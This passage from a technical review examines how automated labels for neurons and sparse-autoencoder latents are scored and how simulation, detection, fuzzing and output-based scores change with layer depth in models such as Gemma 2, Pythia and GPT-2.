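Bills and colleagues compared the labels with baselines that ignore context. One was a lookup table, which stores a neuron's average activation on each token and predicts that average wherever the token appears. If a neuron fires with strength 8 on every "stop", the table is exactly right. If it fires with the same strength only when "stop" follows "don't", and this is half of the time, the table predicts 4 whether or not "don't" comes first. In another baseline, GPT-4 wrote a label from the top entries in the table.

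The table is hard to beat for neurons that respond to single tokens, because it has a separate number for every token while a label is one short phrase. A label could therefore score below the table and still be correct. The table's advantage is smaller for neurons that depend on context. Dan Mossing, one of the researchers, used such comparisons to find neurons with less trivial behaviour, including some that respond to similes.

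Low scores may also reflect the choice to label neurons, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Bills and colleagues tested this at layer 10 by searching for directions that were easier to label. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it and simulate its activations from the label, adjusted the direction so that its activations matched the simulation better, and repeated these steps. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

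Layer 10 therefore contains directions that are much easier to label than its neurons. However, the search optimised the score directly, so it does not show how much of the layer's content these directions cover. Without the same search at other layers, it also can't show whether such directions become rarer toward the output.

Even the best scores overstate how accurate the labels are. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons in two ways. The tests checked whether a neuron fires on all text that refers to the labelled concept and on no other text, and whether the neuron carries that concept's effect on the model's output. Even the most confident labels were far from faithful. A label can fit a neuron's strongest activations well but fail to fit many of its weaker ones.

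### Dictionaries for Pythia

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used simulation to compare SAE latents with other directions in the residual stream. Their main model was Pythia-70M, a six-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. GPT-4 wrote each label from five strongly activating fragments of 64 tokens. GPT-3.5 then predicted the activations on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones. The researchers used the weaker model for scoring because GPT-4's public API did not return the token probabilities that the method needs.

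The baselines were the vector's own coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components. Independent component analysis (ICA), the strongest baseline, finds directions whose values are as far as possible from a normal distribution. This favours directions whose values are usually small and occasionally very large, much like those of latents.

The latents' labels scored far higher overall than the baselines' labels, but the lead shrank with depth. At layer 4 the latents scored about the same as ICA, and in the last layer they scored only slightly higher than the baselines. When Cunningham and colleagues scored the labels on random fragments alone, all scores were much lower, but the latents still scored higher than the baselines, especially in the early layers.

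The lead could shrink without the SAE's score falling if the baselines improved. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, but also that later latents may be more complex, or easier to describe by their effect on the output. The explainer did not see those effects. GPT-4 also sometimes struggled with patterns that depend on the next or previous token rather than the current one.

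One latent in layer 5, the last layer, is easier to describe by its effect than by the text that activates it. It fires on tokens inside parentheses, and the tokens it promotes most are all versions of a closing parenthesis. A label based on the activating text might list dates, acronyms and other phrases that come before a closing parenthesis, and a scorer would then mark every date, even those outside parentheses. With the label "say a closing parenthesis", the scorer would still have to judge at each token how likely the parenthesis is to close.

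The kind of label may matter even within a single layer. Cunningham and colleagues print the labels for the first five latents in their layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary:

| Label by GPT-4 | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number "5", with weaker activation for personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
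| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

The two labels that name a specific character score highest, and the one closest to a topic scores much lower. Five labels are too few to establish a rule, but they show how the average score could fall across layers without any label getting worse. Suppose labels for exact strings always score 0.56 and topic labels always score 0.19. If the share of topic labels rises from 20% in an early layer to 60% in a later one, the average falls from 0.49 to 0.34. The structured labels that Boggust and colleagues collected from other models do shift from word forms toward categories.

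A score that does not involve predicting individual tokens also provides some evidence of a decline. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, a method that labels a direction from the short phrases that activate it most. A language model then writes new text to fit the label, and the score is how much more strongly the direction responds to this text than to unrelated text. Scores were worse in later layers for directions from an early kind of dictionary trained on the language model BERT.

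Activations predicted on the wrong token can't explain that decline, because the score compares whole pieces of text. But phrase length matters a great deal for SASC, and short phrases may leave out context that directions in later layers depend on.

### Newer scorers at single depths

More recent papers use stronger scorers but report less about depth. Paulo and colleagues combine simulation scores from four layers of Gemma 2 9B. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) gives one simulation score for each kind of dictionary trained on a model's MLPs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scores labels with Gemini Flash, but at only one layer in each of two models.

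These scores can't be combined into a curve by depth because they depend too much on the setup. For SAEs on Pythia-160M, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose report simulation scores of 0.28 and 0.30, with Llama 3.1 70B as scorer. For layer 8 of the same model, van der Ben and colleagues report averages between 0.57 and 0.71 across four text collections. The dictionaries, passages and scorers all differ, and any of these could account for much of the gap.

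In the second set of scores, the latents and the scorer stayed the same, but changing the text collection moved the average simulation score by up to 0.14 and the average detection score by only 0.03. A difference of 0.14 in simulation score between two layers would therefore mean little if the passages for each layer came from different kinds of text.

Scores for individual latents were even less stable. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between latents:

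$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{between}}{\sigma^2_{between}+\sigma^2_{within}}$$

$\sigma^2_{between}$ is the variance between latents, and $\sigma^2_{within}$ is the variance of one latent's score when the conditions change. For simulation, repeating the random draw of passages gave values of −0.02 for Pythia and −0.05 for Apertus-8B. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when there are no stable differences between latents. A latent that scored well on one draw was no more likely than any other to score well on the next. Scores were far more consistent when the labels were reworded, with values of 0.86 and 0.93.

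This is a serious problem for choosing individual latents by their scores, but less serious for comparing layers, because random errors largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of latents. Cunningham and colleagues also used the same text collection for every layer, so differences in text cannot explain their trend.

### Right about the passage, wrong about the token

A simulation score can be low even if the label describes the right kind of text. For example, the label for the layer 8 latent for URLs with query parameters did well on fuzzing but poorly on simulation. Suppose a 32-token passage contains a ten-token URL, and the latent fires equally strongly on two of those ten tokens. The table gives the correlation for three predictions a scorer might make from the label.

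| Tokens the scorer predicts as active | Correlation with the real activations |
|---|---|
| The correct two | 1.00 |
| All ten tokens of the URL | 0.38 |
| Two other tokens in the URL | −0.07 |

All three predictions would count as correct under detection. Fuzzing is also easy here, because correct marks are on part of a URL, which fits the label, while marks on random inactive tokens usually fall on ordinary text. The scorer never has to choose between parts of the URL.

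Paulo and colleagues give a similar example from layer 16. The label describes verbs, prepositions and adverbs that connect clauses or indicate movement or progression. In one passage the latent fires within "to close down", but the simulating model predicted that it would fire on "waited" and on the "to" in "to speak". Both predictions are reasonable given the label but wrong. The simulation score is 0.04.

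The same label has an embedding score of 0.74, where guessing would score 0.5 on average. A small model turns the label and each passage into vectors, and the score measures how well the similarity between the label's vector and each passage's vector separates activating passages from the rest. Most of the activating passages mention motion, so the label helps find them, but it is almost useless for finding the active token.

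Conversely, a layer 24 latent with a label about conjunctions and logical operators has a simulation score of 0.73 but an embedding score of only 0.43. The simulating model correctly picks out "plus" in a sentence about the cost of a unit and its installation, but the embedding model does not match the label to the sentence because the sentence as a whole has little to do with conjunctions. Paulo and colleagues chose these latents because their scores disagree, so their layers are not evidence of a trend with depth.

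A stronger scorer reduces the disagreement only slightly. On a set of 100 latents, replacing Llama 3.1 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for simulation raised the rank correlation between simulation and detection scores from 0.31 to 0.38. Better labels can also raise one score without the other. Labels written by people had a median simulation score of 0.36, compared with 0.29 for Llama's labels, but the median detection score was 0.74 for both. People may have described more precisely which tokens matter, and detection does not measure that precision.

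Simulation can also miss errors that detection catches. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose computed simulation scores only on passages that activate the latent, while half of their detection passages did not activate it. A label that also fits many non-activating passages would lower the detection score but might not affect the simulation score.

Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.44 between detection and simulation scores. This correlation is across individual labels, so it only weakly constrains the average scores for each layer. In one set of their tests, the middle half of detection scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. With that much variation between latents, the average detection score could rise by 0.05 from one layer to another while the average simulation score fell by the same amount, and the overall correlation would barely change.

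One score may therefore show a trend with depth that another does not. In Gemma 2 9B, detection and fuzzing scores are lowest in the earliest layers, whereas simulation scores for GPT-2 XL's neurons fell with depth. The models and units differ as well as the scores, so separating these causes would require simulation scores for the same Gemma labels at each layer.

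## Detection and fuzzing scores across the layers of Gemma 2 9B

Paulo and colleagues found that detection and fuzzing scores in Gemma 2 9B were lower in the earliest layers and roughly constant after the first few. They scored about 300 labels at each layer, using the residual-stream dictionaries with 131k latents. Llama 3.1 70B, compressed to 4-bit weights, wrote and scored the labels.

The results for each layer appear only in a chart of medians and interquartile ranges, without printed values, so the size of the dip is hard to state. A separate test set covers more than 500 latents. Each label was tested on 100 passages that activate the latent, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 100 that do not.

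| What the labels describe | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, 131k dictionaries | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Latents, 16k dictionaries | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Neurons, counting only the 32 most active on each token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Latents of an untrained dictionary | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Latents given another latent's label at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Paulo and colleagues do not state how the test set is divided among layers, so 0.76 and 0.74 may not be typical of the whole model. But the table shows that a layer's median detection score would only have to fall to 0.59 for its labels to be no better than those for neurons.

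The scores are also constant only within a margin of error. In the test set, the middle half of detection scores ran from 0.63 to 0.85. If scores within one layer vary as much and are roughly normally distributed, the median of 300 labels has a standard error of about 0.012. A difference between two layers would then be clear only if it exceeded 0.03, and a slow drift of 0.01 or 0.02 over the upper 35 layers would be easy to miss on a chart.

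### Eight labels from one sentence

To illustrate the labels, Paulo and colleagues took a sentence from web text about a woman with an "awesome opportunity" and picked four of its tokens. At several layers, they then randomly chose latents that were strongly active on those tokens, without regard to the latents' labels or scores.

| Layer | Label, shortened | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
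| 0 | Proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 0 | Various nouns for sports, social groups and objects | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0 | Adjectives for expertise, such as "experienced" and "skilled" | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 5 | Feminine third-person pronouns and nouns indicating female presence | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 5 | A pronoun that signals the start of a quotation | 0.90 | 0.82 |
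| 15 | First-, second- and third-person pronouns | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 20 | Actions, services or objects related to online accounts | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 40 | Verbs of necessity, ability, preparedness or opportunity | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The columns follow the order in the original caption, with detection first, but they may be swapped. Paulo and colleagues expect a label that names common tokens without their context to do well on fuzzing and less well on detection. The layer 15 label is of this kind, since a large share of all passages contain a pronoun, yet its detection score is the higher one in the table. Swapping the columns would not change which labels did well or badly.

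Layer 0 has both good and vague labels. The label about expertise scored above the test-set medians, while the two lists of nouns are too broad to help a scorer much. The lowest detection score among the eight labels is at layer 40, and eight labels are too few to show how scores change across layers. They do suggest that a low median at layer 0 could come from a larger share of vague labels, even if other labels there are good.

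A median can exaggerate such a change. Suppose the scores of precise labels are spread evenly between 0.75 and 0.95, and those of vague labels between 0.50 and 0.70. If the share of vague labels rises from 30% to 60%, the mean falls from 0.78 to 0.70, but the median falls from 0.81 to 0.67.

### Possible causes of the early dip

Paulo and colleagues report the dip without explaining it, so the explanations below are all hypotheses.

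The explainer's prompt may suit early latents badly. It instructs the explainer to summarise patterns instead of giving examples of important tokens, and not to list possible interpretations. This makes sense for a latent about a topic, but some latents fire on a few unrelated tokens, and the best label for those is a list. Dooms and Wilhelm found one in GPT-2 small that fires on "Anglo", "Alred" and "Pf". An explainer that follows the prompt will probably label such a latent something like "proper nouns". Latents tied to particular tokens should be most common in the earliest layers, so the prompt would hurt the labels there most.

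Some published labels show the explainer doing this even when one token would be enough. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used a pipeline based on the same method, with Llama 3.1 70B as explainer. One latent fired on the fragment "lat" in each of its three top passages, in words such as "latimes" and "superlativeness", but its label starts "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". This label looks very much like the two weak ones at layer 0, but it is only indirect evidence about Gemma, because the latent comes from a late layer of a model with random weights and its weaker activations may have involved other tokens.

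Previous-token latents could produce similar labels. Attention in the first layers can copy a token's identity to the next position, and a latent that detects this copy fires on whatever follows "of", for example. The marked words are then nouns of every kind, and an explainer that focuses on them will describe nouns, although the latent is responding to the token before. Cunningham and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes struggled with such patterns in Pythia-70M.

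A prompt that draws attention to the surrounding words should help with these latents. Paulo and colleagues tried one that had the explainer describe the marked words and then their surroundings before writing the label. The median fuzzing score stayed at 0.76, and the median detection score was 0.73 instead of 0.74. However, these medians cover the whole test set, so a gain limited to the first few of 42 layers would hardly show. It is also unclear whether previous-token latents are more common at layer 0 than at layer 5, where both sample labels are good.

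A third possibility is that the label names the right token but leaves out the context the latent needs. How much this costs depends on how common the token is. Suppose a latent fires on "the" only in titles, and its label is just "the word 'the'". If 5% of all tokens are "the", the chance that a random passage of 32 tokens contains at least one is

$$1-0.95^{32}\approx 0.81$$

A scorer with this label would accept every activating passage and about 81% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.60. If the word made up only one token in 10,000, the scorer would accept just 0.3% of the other passages, and its balanced accuracy would be almost perfect despite the same omission.

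This explanation works only if many early latents respond to very common tokens in special contexts. If it is right, detection should also dip more than fuzzing, because most of the wrong marks in fuzzing fall on other words, which a scorer can reject without knowing the context. Paulo and colleagues describe the dip without separating the two scores. The weak sample labels at layer 0 don't name a common token, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

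The uneven sparsity of the dictionaries is a less likely cause. L0 is at the low end for this set at layers 0, 1 and 2 (30, 33 and 36), but it is also 30 at layer 13. It then jumps to 56 at layer 14 and 55 at layer 15, drops back to 35 at layer 16, and makes similar jumps in later layers. Paulo and colleagues found constant scores throughout this part of the model. If an L0 of 30 were enough to lower the scores, layer 13 should dip too. An L0 of 30 could still be a poor choice for layer 0 in particular, since the right number of active latents may differ between layers.

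The use of 32-token passages is an even less likely explanation for the early dip. Changing the passage length made little difference to scores in the test set. Short passages should also mainly lower the scores of latents that depend on distant text, which are probably more common in later layers. If anything, longer passages might raise the later scores and make the early dip look deeper.

The vague sample labels best fit the first two explanations, the prompt and previous-token latents. An easy way to test both would be to relabel the same layer 0 latents, once with a prompt that permits lists and once with a prompt that asks about the preceding token.

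### Level scores in models with random weights

The constant scores after the first few layers may not mean that explainers describe latents in layer 40 about as well as those in layer 10. One reason for caution comes from Heap and colleagues, who trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings. A random transformer has learned nothing about language, so good labels for its latents can't reflect learned concepts.

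They scored 100 latents per dictionary by fuzzing and reported the AUROC, the probability that the scorer rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlap across the layers. A control model scored near chance. It had trained weights but received fresh random noise in place of each occurrence of a token, so a word had no consistent vector.

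The control suggests why random models do so well. Their layers scramble the vectors, but the same word still enters as the same vector each time. Heap and colleagues show in a simplified case that scrambling need not destroy sparse structure. Let $z$ be a long list of concept strengths, nearly all zero, and let the columns of $D$ be the concepts' directions. If a layer only multiplies its input by a random matrix $W$, then

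$$x = Dz \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but $z$ stays the same, so a dictionary trained on the output could in principle find the same concepts as one trained on the input. Real layers are more complicated. In toy experiments, random networks with a nonlinear step seemed to make their inputs sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in a random transformer.

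Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each latent's activation over the distinct tokens in the passages given to the explainer. As in Liu and Deng's test, entropy is 0 when a latent activates on only one token and rises as its activation spreads over more of them. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. It was usually lower in the random models, whose latents did not become more complex toward the output.

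This fits the expected shift away from single words, and is based on activations rather than labels. The fuzzing curve does not show this shift. In the random versions of the largest model, latents that fired on more kinds of token generally scored worse. This link was weaker in the trained version, because some latents fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Labels for single words and labels for broader concepts can therefore have the same average score, so Gemma's flat scores are compatible with a large change in what the labels describe.

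Scores for trained and random models do not always overlap. In the smallest Pythia model, the random versions scored relatively low, and their gap with the trained model narrowed as models grew. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, report a sizeable gap in two larger models. They used dictionaries for MLP outputs at a middle layer, and GPT-4o both wrote and scored the labels.

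| Mean score | Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, trained model | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| MLP neurons, trained model | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| MLP neurons, random model | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Most of the gap in Gemma seems to come from the dictionary. The random baseline consists of neurons, not latents, and the trained model's neurons score only 0.03 higher than it in Gemma and about 0.10 higher in Llama. This does not contradict the results of Heap and colleagues, because they trained a dictionary on each random model.

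### What the scores miss

A dictionary can have a fairly high average score even when a person can't interpret many of its latents. One member of the team that produced the table above read the ten strongest passages for each of 50 SAE latents from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, without knowing which method had produced them. This reader found a surface pattern in 6 latents, a concept in 9, and no clear pattern in the other 35. The automated scores for the same dictionary averaged 0.78.

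The scoring may be part of the explanation. As Ye and colleagues describe it, the scorer sees 14 passages, two of which activate the latent, and the score is the share it classifies correctly. A scorer that called every passage inactive would get 12 of 14 right, or 0.86, which is higher than any mean in the table. The scores are therefore not comparable with those of Paulo and colleagues, who used equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. The human result also comes from one person's reading of 50 latents, and a stricter or more lenient reader might have sorted them quite differently.

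Even with equal numbers, easy counterexamples could hide a decline in the later layers. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) ran models on short sentences such as "This is a shovel", added a compatible adjective such as "yellow", and measured what share of the latents active on the noun switched off. The share was smaller in early layers and levelled off at around 50% in deeper ones. They tested Gemma 3 at five sizes, GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

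A latent in a later layer might fire on "shovel" except when an adjective comes before it. The label "shovels" omits this condition but would still get an almost perfect detection score against random passages. If labels in later layers omit such conditions more often, they could become less accurate with depth while their detection scores stayed level.

Bolik and colleagues compared label scores for latents that switched off with scores for those that stayed on. The latents that switched off tended to score slightly lower, but the group means were often within each other's error bars. The study also used random counterexamples, so one would expect a small difference even if the labels missed a great deal.

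A harder test would take counterexamples from similar latents. Paulo and colleagues suggest choosing latents with nearby decoder directions, and cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels did not distinguish between such neighbours. For a latent about evidence in court, the counterexamples would include "evidence" in scientific papers. Paulo and colleagues did not run this test by layer. If scores on it stayed level after the first few layers, that would be much better evidence that labels remain equally accurate.

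The scores also cover only what the dictionary captures. In Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained a much smaller dictionary than usual, with two latents per dimension of the vector instead of 64, and four latents active on each token instead of 32. It reconstructed the vectors much worse than their usual dictionaries, but its label scores were similar. Two layers could therefore have equal scores even if one dictionary leaves out far more of its layer than the other.

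### Other models

The Pythia models show a different pattern from this dip. Heap and colleagues report that both fuzzing and detection scores fell with depth in the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, but did not decline overall in the one-billion-parameter model.

Model size may be part of the reason. The smallest Pythia model has only six layers, so the first few make up half the model, and the last of those few is close to the output. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained a dictionary at only every fourth layer, so a dip confined to the first few layers would affect one or two points on that curve, each based on 100 latents.

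The dictionaries also differ. Heap and colleagues used TopK with 32 active latents at every layer, while Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU and an L0 that varies by layer. Dictionary quality alone can change how scores vary with depth. When Heap and colleagues trained one set for Pythia-1B on only a million tokens, its label scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers and then fell sharply with depth, unlike those of the fully trained set. Too little training probably does not explain the decline in the smaller models, though, since ten times as much data gave qualitatively similar results for the two models they retested.

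Ye and colleagues scored labels at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M. In discussing their results, they describe a trend with depth in how well latents separate the attributes of an entity, but they describe none in label scores. Their dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B reconstruct the MLP output and have 16k latents, so their scores would not exactly replicate the residual-stream result.

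Bolik and colleagues scored labels at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth. In a 42-layer model, the first of these would be around layer 10, well past the dip in Gemma 2 9B.

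## Labels for what activates a latent and for what it promotes

A latent that mainly promotes certain words can score badly on detection and fuzzing, even if that role is simple. One example that Paulo and colleagues found is latent 157 at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. It makes the model write words associated with reputation, and it fires where such words are likely to come next. The text before those words has no simple description, and the latent's detection score is only 0.6.

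If such latents are more common near the output, labels written from activating text will leave out more of what latents do there. Researchers can test this by altering a latent, labelling the resulting change in the model's output and scoring that label.

### Intervention scores in Gemma 2 9B

For their intervention score, Paulo and colleagues wrote a new set of labels. They cut each prompt off at the first token where the latent fires, raised its activation there and recorded which tokens became more likely. From ten such prompts, the explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, summarised what the latent promotes. Gemma then continued 30 other prompts by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the latent's activation raised. The score is

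$$S=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i\sim G_I(x)}[\log p(z\mid i)]-\mathbb{E}_{g\sim G(x)}[\log p(z\mid g)]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $z$ is the label, $i$ is a continuation written while the latent is altered and $g$ is a normal one. The scorer, also Llama 3.1 8B, reads a continuation and assigns the label a probability $p$. Suppose the label is "reputation", and its probability is 1 in 10,000 after $g$ and 1 in 1,000 after $i$. The difference in natural log probability is ln 10, or about 2.3.

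Steering the model strongly enough with almost any latent makes that latent easy to describe, because the model then writes much the same thing every time. Paulo and colleagues therefore set the steering strength for each latent so that the model's next-token probabilities changed by a fixed amount.

Intervention scores were higher in later layers, which Paulo and colleagues think is probably because those layers are closer to the output. Latents from a dictionary with random weights scored low even in late layers, so closeness alone does not produce a high score. The higher scores also can't be explained by later interventions having larger effects, because the amount of change in the output was held fixed. Early interventions may score lower because they spread that change over many unrelated tokens.

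At layer 32, latents with lower fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores. This supports the idea that some latents seem uninterpretable only because their labels were based on what activates them instead of what they promote, but the correlation is weak. There is little correlation in the early layers, where intervention scores are all so small that one could hardly appear. There is also little at layer 41, the last, where one would expect a latent's effect on the output to matter most. Paulo and colleagues have no clear explanation for the layer 41 result.

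### Output labels for the same latents

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to label a latent. MaxAct uses the text that activates the latent most. VocabProj uses the tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes or suppresses. TokenChange amplifies the latent while the model processes random text, then uses the tokens whose logits change most. The comparison used 40 latents from each dictionary at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small.

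Each label went through two tests. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the output test, the model under study generated three sets of text, one with this latent amplified and each of the others with a different random latent amplified. The label passed if GPT-4o mini matched it to the set from this latent, which would happen a third of the time by guessing.

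MaxAct labels did better on the input test and the other two kinds did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining all three kinds of evidence generally worked best on both tests. VocabProj labels gradually improved with depth on the output test. Some of this improvement is due to the projection itself, which is least reliable in early layers.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared MaxAct and VocabProj labels by hand for 100 latents that passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the latents and had no clear relation for 13%. For 23%, they described different aspects of the latent that made sense together. For the remaining 23%, the promoted tokens expressed a broader concept than the activating text. Labeling the same latent from its outputs instead of its inputs can therefore produce a more abstract label.

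*SAEs Are Good for Steering* reports a clearer split by depth in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, based on 100 random latents per layer. Input scores, which compare the tokens a latent promotes with those that activate it, are high in the first half of the model and near zero in the last third. Output scores, which test whether amplifying the latent makes its promoted tokens more likely, follow the opposite pattern, and both scores are low in between.

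Latent 9508 at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B activates on "primary", and its decoder direction also points to "primary". Its input score is 0.82, and its output score is close to zero. Under strong steering, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". Latent 8827 at layer 22 promotes "hair" but doesn't activate most strongly on any form of that word. Its input score is 0 and its output score is 0.81, and moderate steering produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

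The first example shows that a latent can affect the output even when its output score is near zero. Later layers turned "primary" into a prediction of "school", but the score only covers the tokens listed from the weights. A label for what an early latent promotes has to come from changes in the model's final output.

### Three labels for each latent

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, label latents from such measurements using an agent they built, DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), which runs on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For each latent, the agent writes an input label, an output label and a functional label that connects them. If a latent fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", the functional label describes text about cats leading to affectionate words. When a label scores badly, the agent revises it or collects new evidence,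 for up to ten rounds.

Two measures test the input label. The language model writes some prompts that fit the label and others that are close in meaning but fall outside it. Activation coverage is the share of fitting prompts that activate the latent, and boundary rejection is the share of near misses that do not. The Input score is their harmonic mean:

$$S_{in}=\frac{2\cdot\text{coverage}\cdot\text{rejection}}{\text{coverage}+\text{rejection}}$$

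For the output label, the agent changes the latent's activation in text where it already fires. It keeps the 30 tokens whose logits rise most (promoted) and the 30 whose logits fall most (suppressed), and a judge marks which fit the label. The Output score is the total rise of the fitting promoted tokens minus the total fall of the fitting suppressed tokens, divided by the total rise of all 30 promoted tokens.

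Suppose the logits of "cute", "lovely" and "whilst" rise by 3, 2 and 1, and the logit of "fierce" falls by 1.5. The label "affectionate words" fits "cute" and "lovely", so its score is 5/6, or 0.83. The label "adjectives for animals" fits those two and "fierce", so its score is (5 − 1.5)/6, or 0.58. This penalty keeps the agent from choosing labels so broad that they fit everything.

The Functional score is a judge's rating from 1 to 5 of how well the evidence supports the functional label. A latent passes overall if coverage and rejection are both at least 0.8, the Output score is at least 0.5 and the Functional score is at least 4.

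### Scores by layer before and after refinement

Liu and colleagues labelled 250 latents, 50 from each of five layers, from the 16k Gemma Scope dictionaries for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Each cell gives the average before and after refinement.

| Layer | Activation coverage | Boundary rejection | Output score | Functional score | Latents that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.920 → 0.960 | 0.936 → 0.960 | 0.230 → 0.682 | 2.92 → 3.94 | 10% → 84% |
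| 6 | 0.844 → 0.952 | 0.788 → 0.920 | 0.313 → 0.714 | 2.72 → 3.86 | 6% → 74% |
| 12 | 0.840 → 0.948 | 0.804 → 0.900 | 0.276 → 0.664 | 2.94 → 3.92 | 6% → 74% |
| 18 | 0.864 → 0.904 | 0.748 → 0.908 | 0.338 → 0.719 | 2.62 → 3.94 | 4% → 78% |
| 24 | 0.864 → 0.940 | 0.736 → 0.940 | 0.468 → 0.697 | 3.68 → 4.28 | 14% → 90% |

Before refinement, input labels are best at layer 0 and output labels at layer 24. The rise in Output score also appears with TokenChange, a simpler labelling method. On 20 latents per layer from the same pool, TokenChange labels scored 0.11 at layer 0, 0.27 at layer 6, 0.19 at layer 12, 0.36 at layer 18 and 0.46 at layer 24.

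With only 50 latents per layer, the smaller differences may be chance. Boundary rejection falls by 0.20 from layer 0 to layer 24. Even with the largest possible spread for values between 0 and 1, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.10, so the drop is probably real. The differences among layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 could easily be noise. The data show a drop between layers 0 and 6, but no clear decline after that.

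The Functional score is lowest at layer 18, at 2.62, but layer 6 is only 0.10 higher. If ratings within a layer have a standard deviation of about 1.2, the difference between two layers has a standard error of 0.24, so this is weak evidence that layer 18 is unusual. The score of 3.68 at layer 24 stands out much more.

The differences in Output score between layers nearly disappear after refinement, but the agent can change the prompt, the token position and the strength of the intervention, and it keeps the candidate that scores highest. The refined scores therefore show that the agent can usually find a describable effect at any depth, while the initial scores are a better guide to how hard each layer is to label.

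The Output score is a ratio, so doubling every logit change would leave it the same. These results therefore don't show that early latents have effects as large as later ones. This helps explain why the refined score is 0.682 at layer 0 while the output scores in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, which require a token to become likely, are near zero. Liu and colleagues also accept any coherent set of tokens, even if they differ from the activating word as much as "school" differs from "primary".

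### Why early input labels do well here

Early layers have the best input labels by these measures, but in Gemma 2 9B they have the lowest detection and fuzzing scores. The models and labelling methods differ, but the tests would probably give conflicting results even on the same labels.

Neither coverage nor boundary rejection measures whether a label describes all the text that activates a latent. For example, the GPT-2 latent that fires on the tokens "Anglo", "Alred" and "Pf" could be labeled "the word Anglo". This label could have perfect coverage, because every prompt with the word activates the latent, and perfect boundary rejection, because text about England or Saxons is unlikely to contain "Alred" or "Pf". A detection test would include passages with those two tokens, and a scorer using this label would reject them. If latents that combine unrelated tokens are common in the earliest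 layers, they would lower detection scores there without affecting the Input score.

Refinement may make this problem worse. When coverage is low, the agent's instructions recommend narrowing the label to the observed token pattern. The first label for one latent at layer 18 combined the word "added" with supplements in general. After five rounds, the label covered only words for adding in several languages, and the Input score was 1.0. This label may well be right, but the score would be the same if the latent also fired on something unrelated.

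A near miss is probably also less likely to activate a latent that responds to a word than one that responds to a topic. A latent at layer 0 fires on "progress" and related forms, so a near miss about improvement only has to use other words to avoid activating it. A latent at layer 24 fires on text about eligibility for programmes, and it would be less surprising if a near miss about applications activated it. Boundary rejection could therefore fall in later layers because latents there respond to topics without clear boundaries, even if the labels are as good as labels for topics can be.

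Another part of the study suggests that single tokens are informative beyond the earliest layers. For 100 latents, the agent started not with ordinary text but by running the model on each of about 256,000 vocabulary tokens, placed alone after the start-of-text marker. The refined Input score was 0.885, compared with 0.914 when the agent started from ordinary passages. The agent requested further scans for only five latents, all at layer 18. One of them fired on no token alone, but after the word "Despite" it fired on 39, including "soundness" and "flawless". Liu and colleagues do not report these Input scores by layer, so it is unclear how much more the later layers depended on context.

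### How the two sides are related

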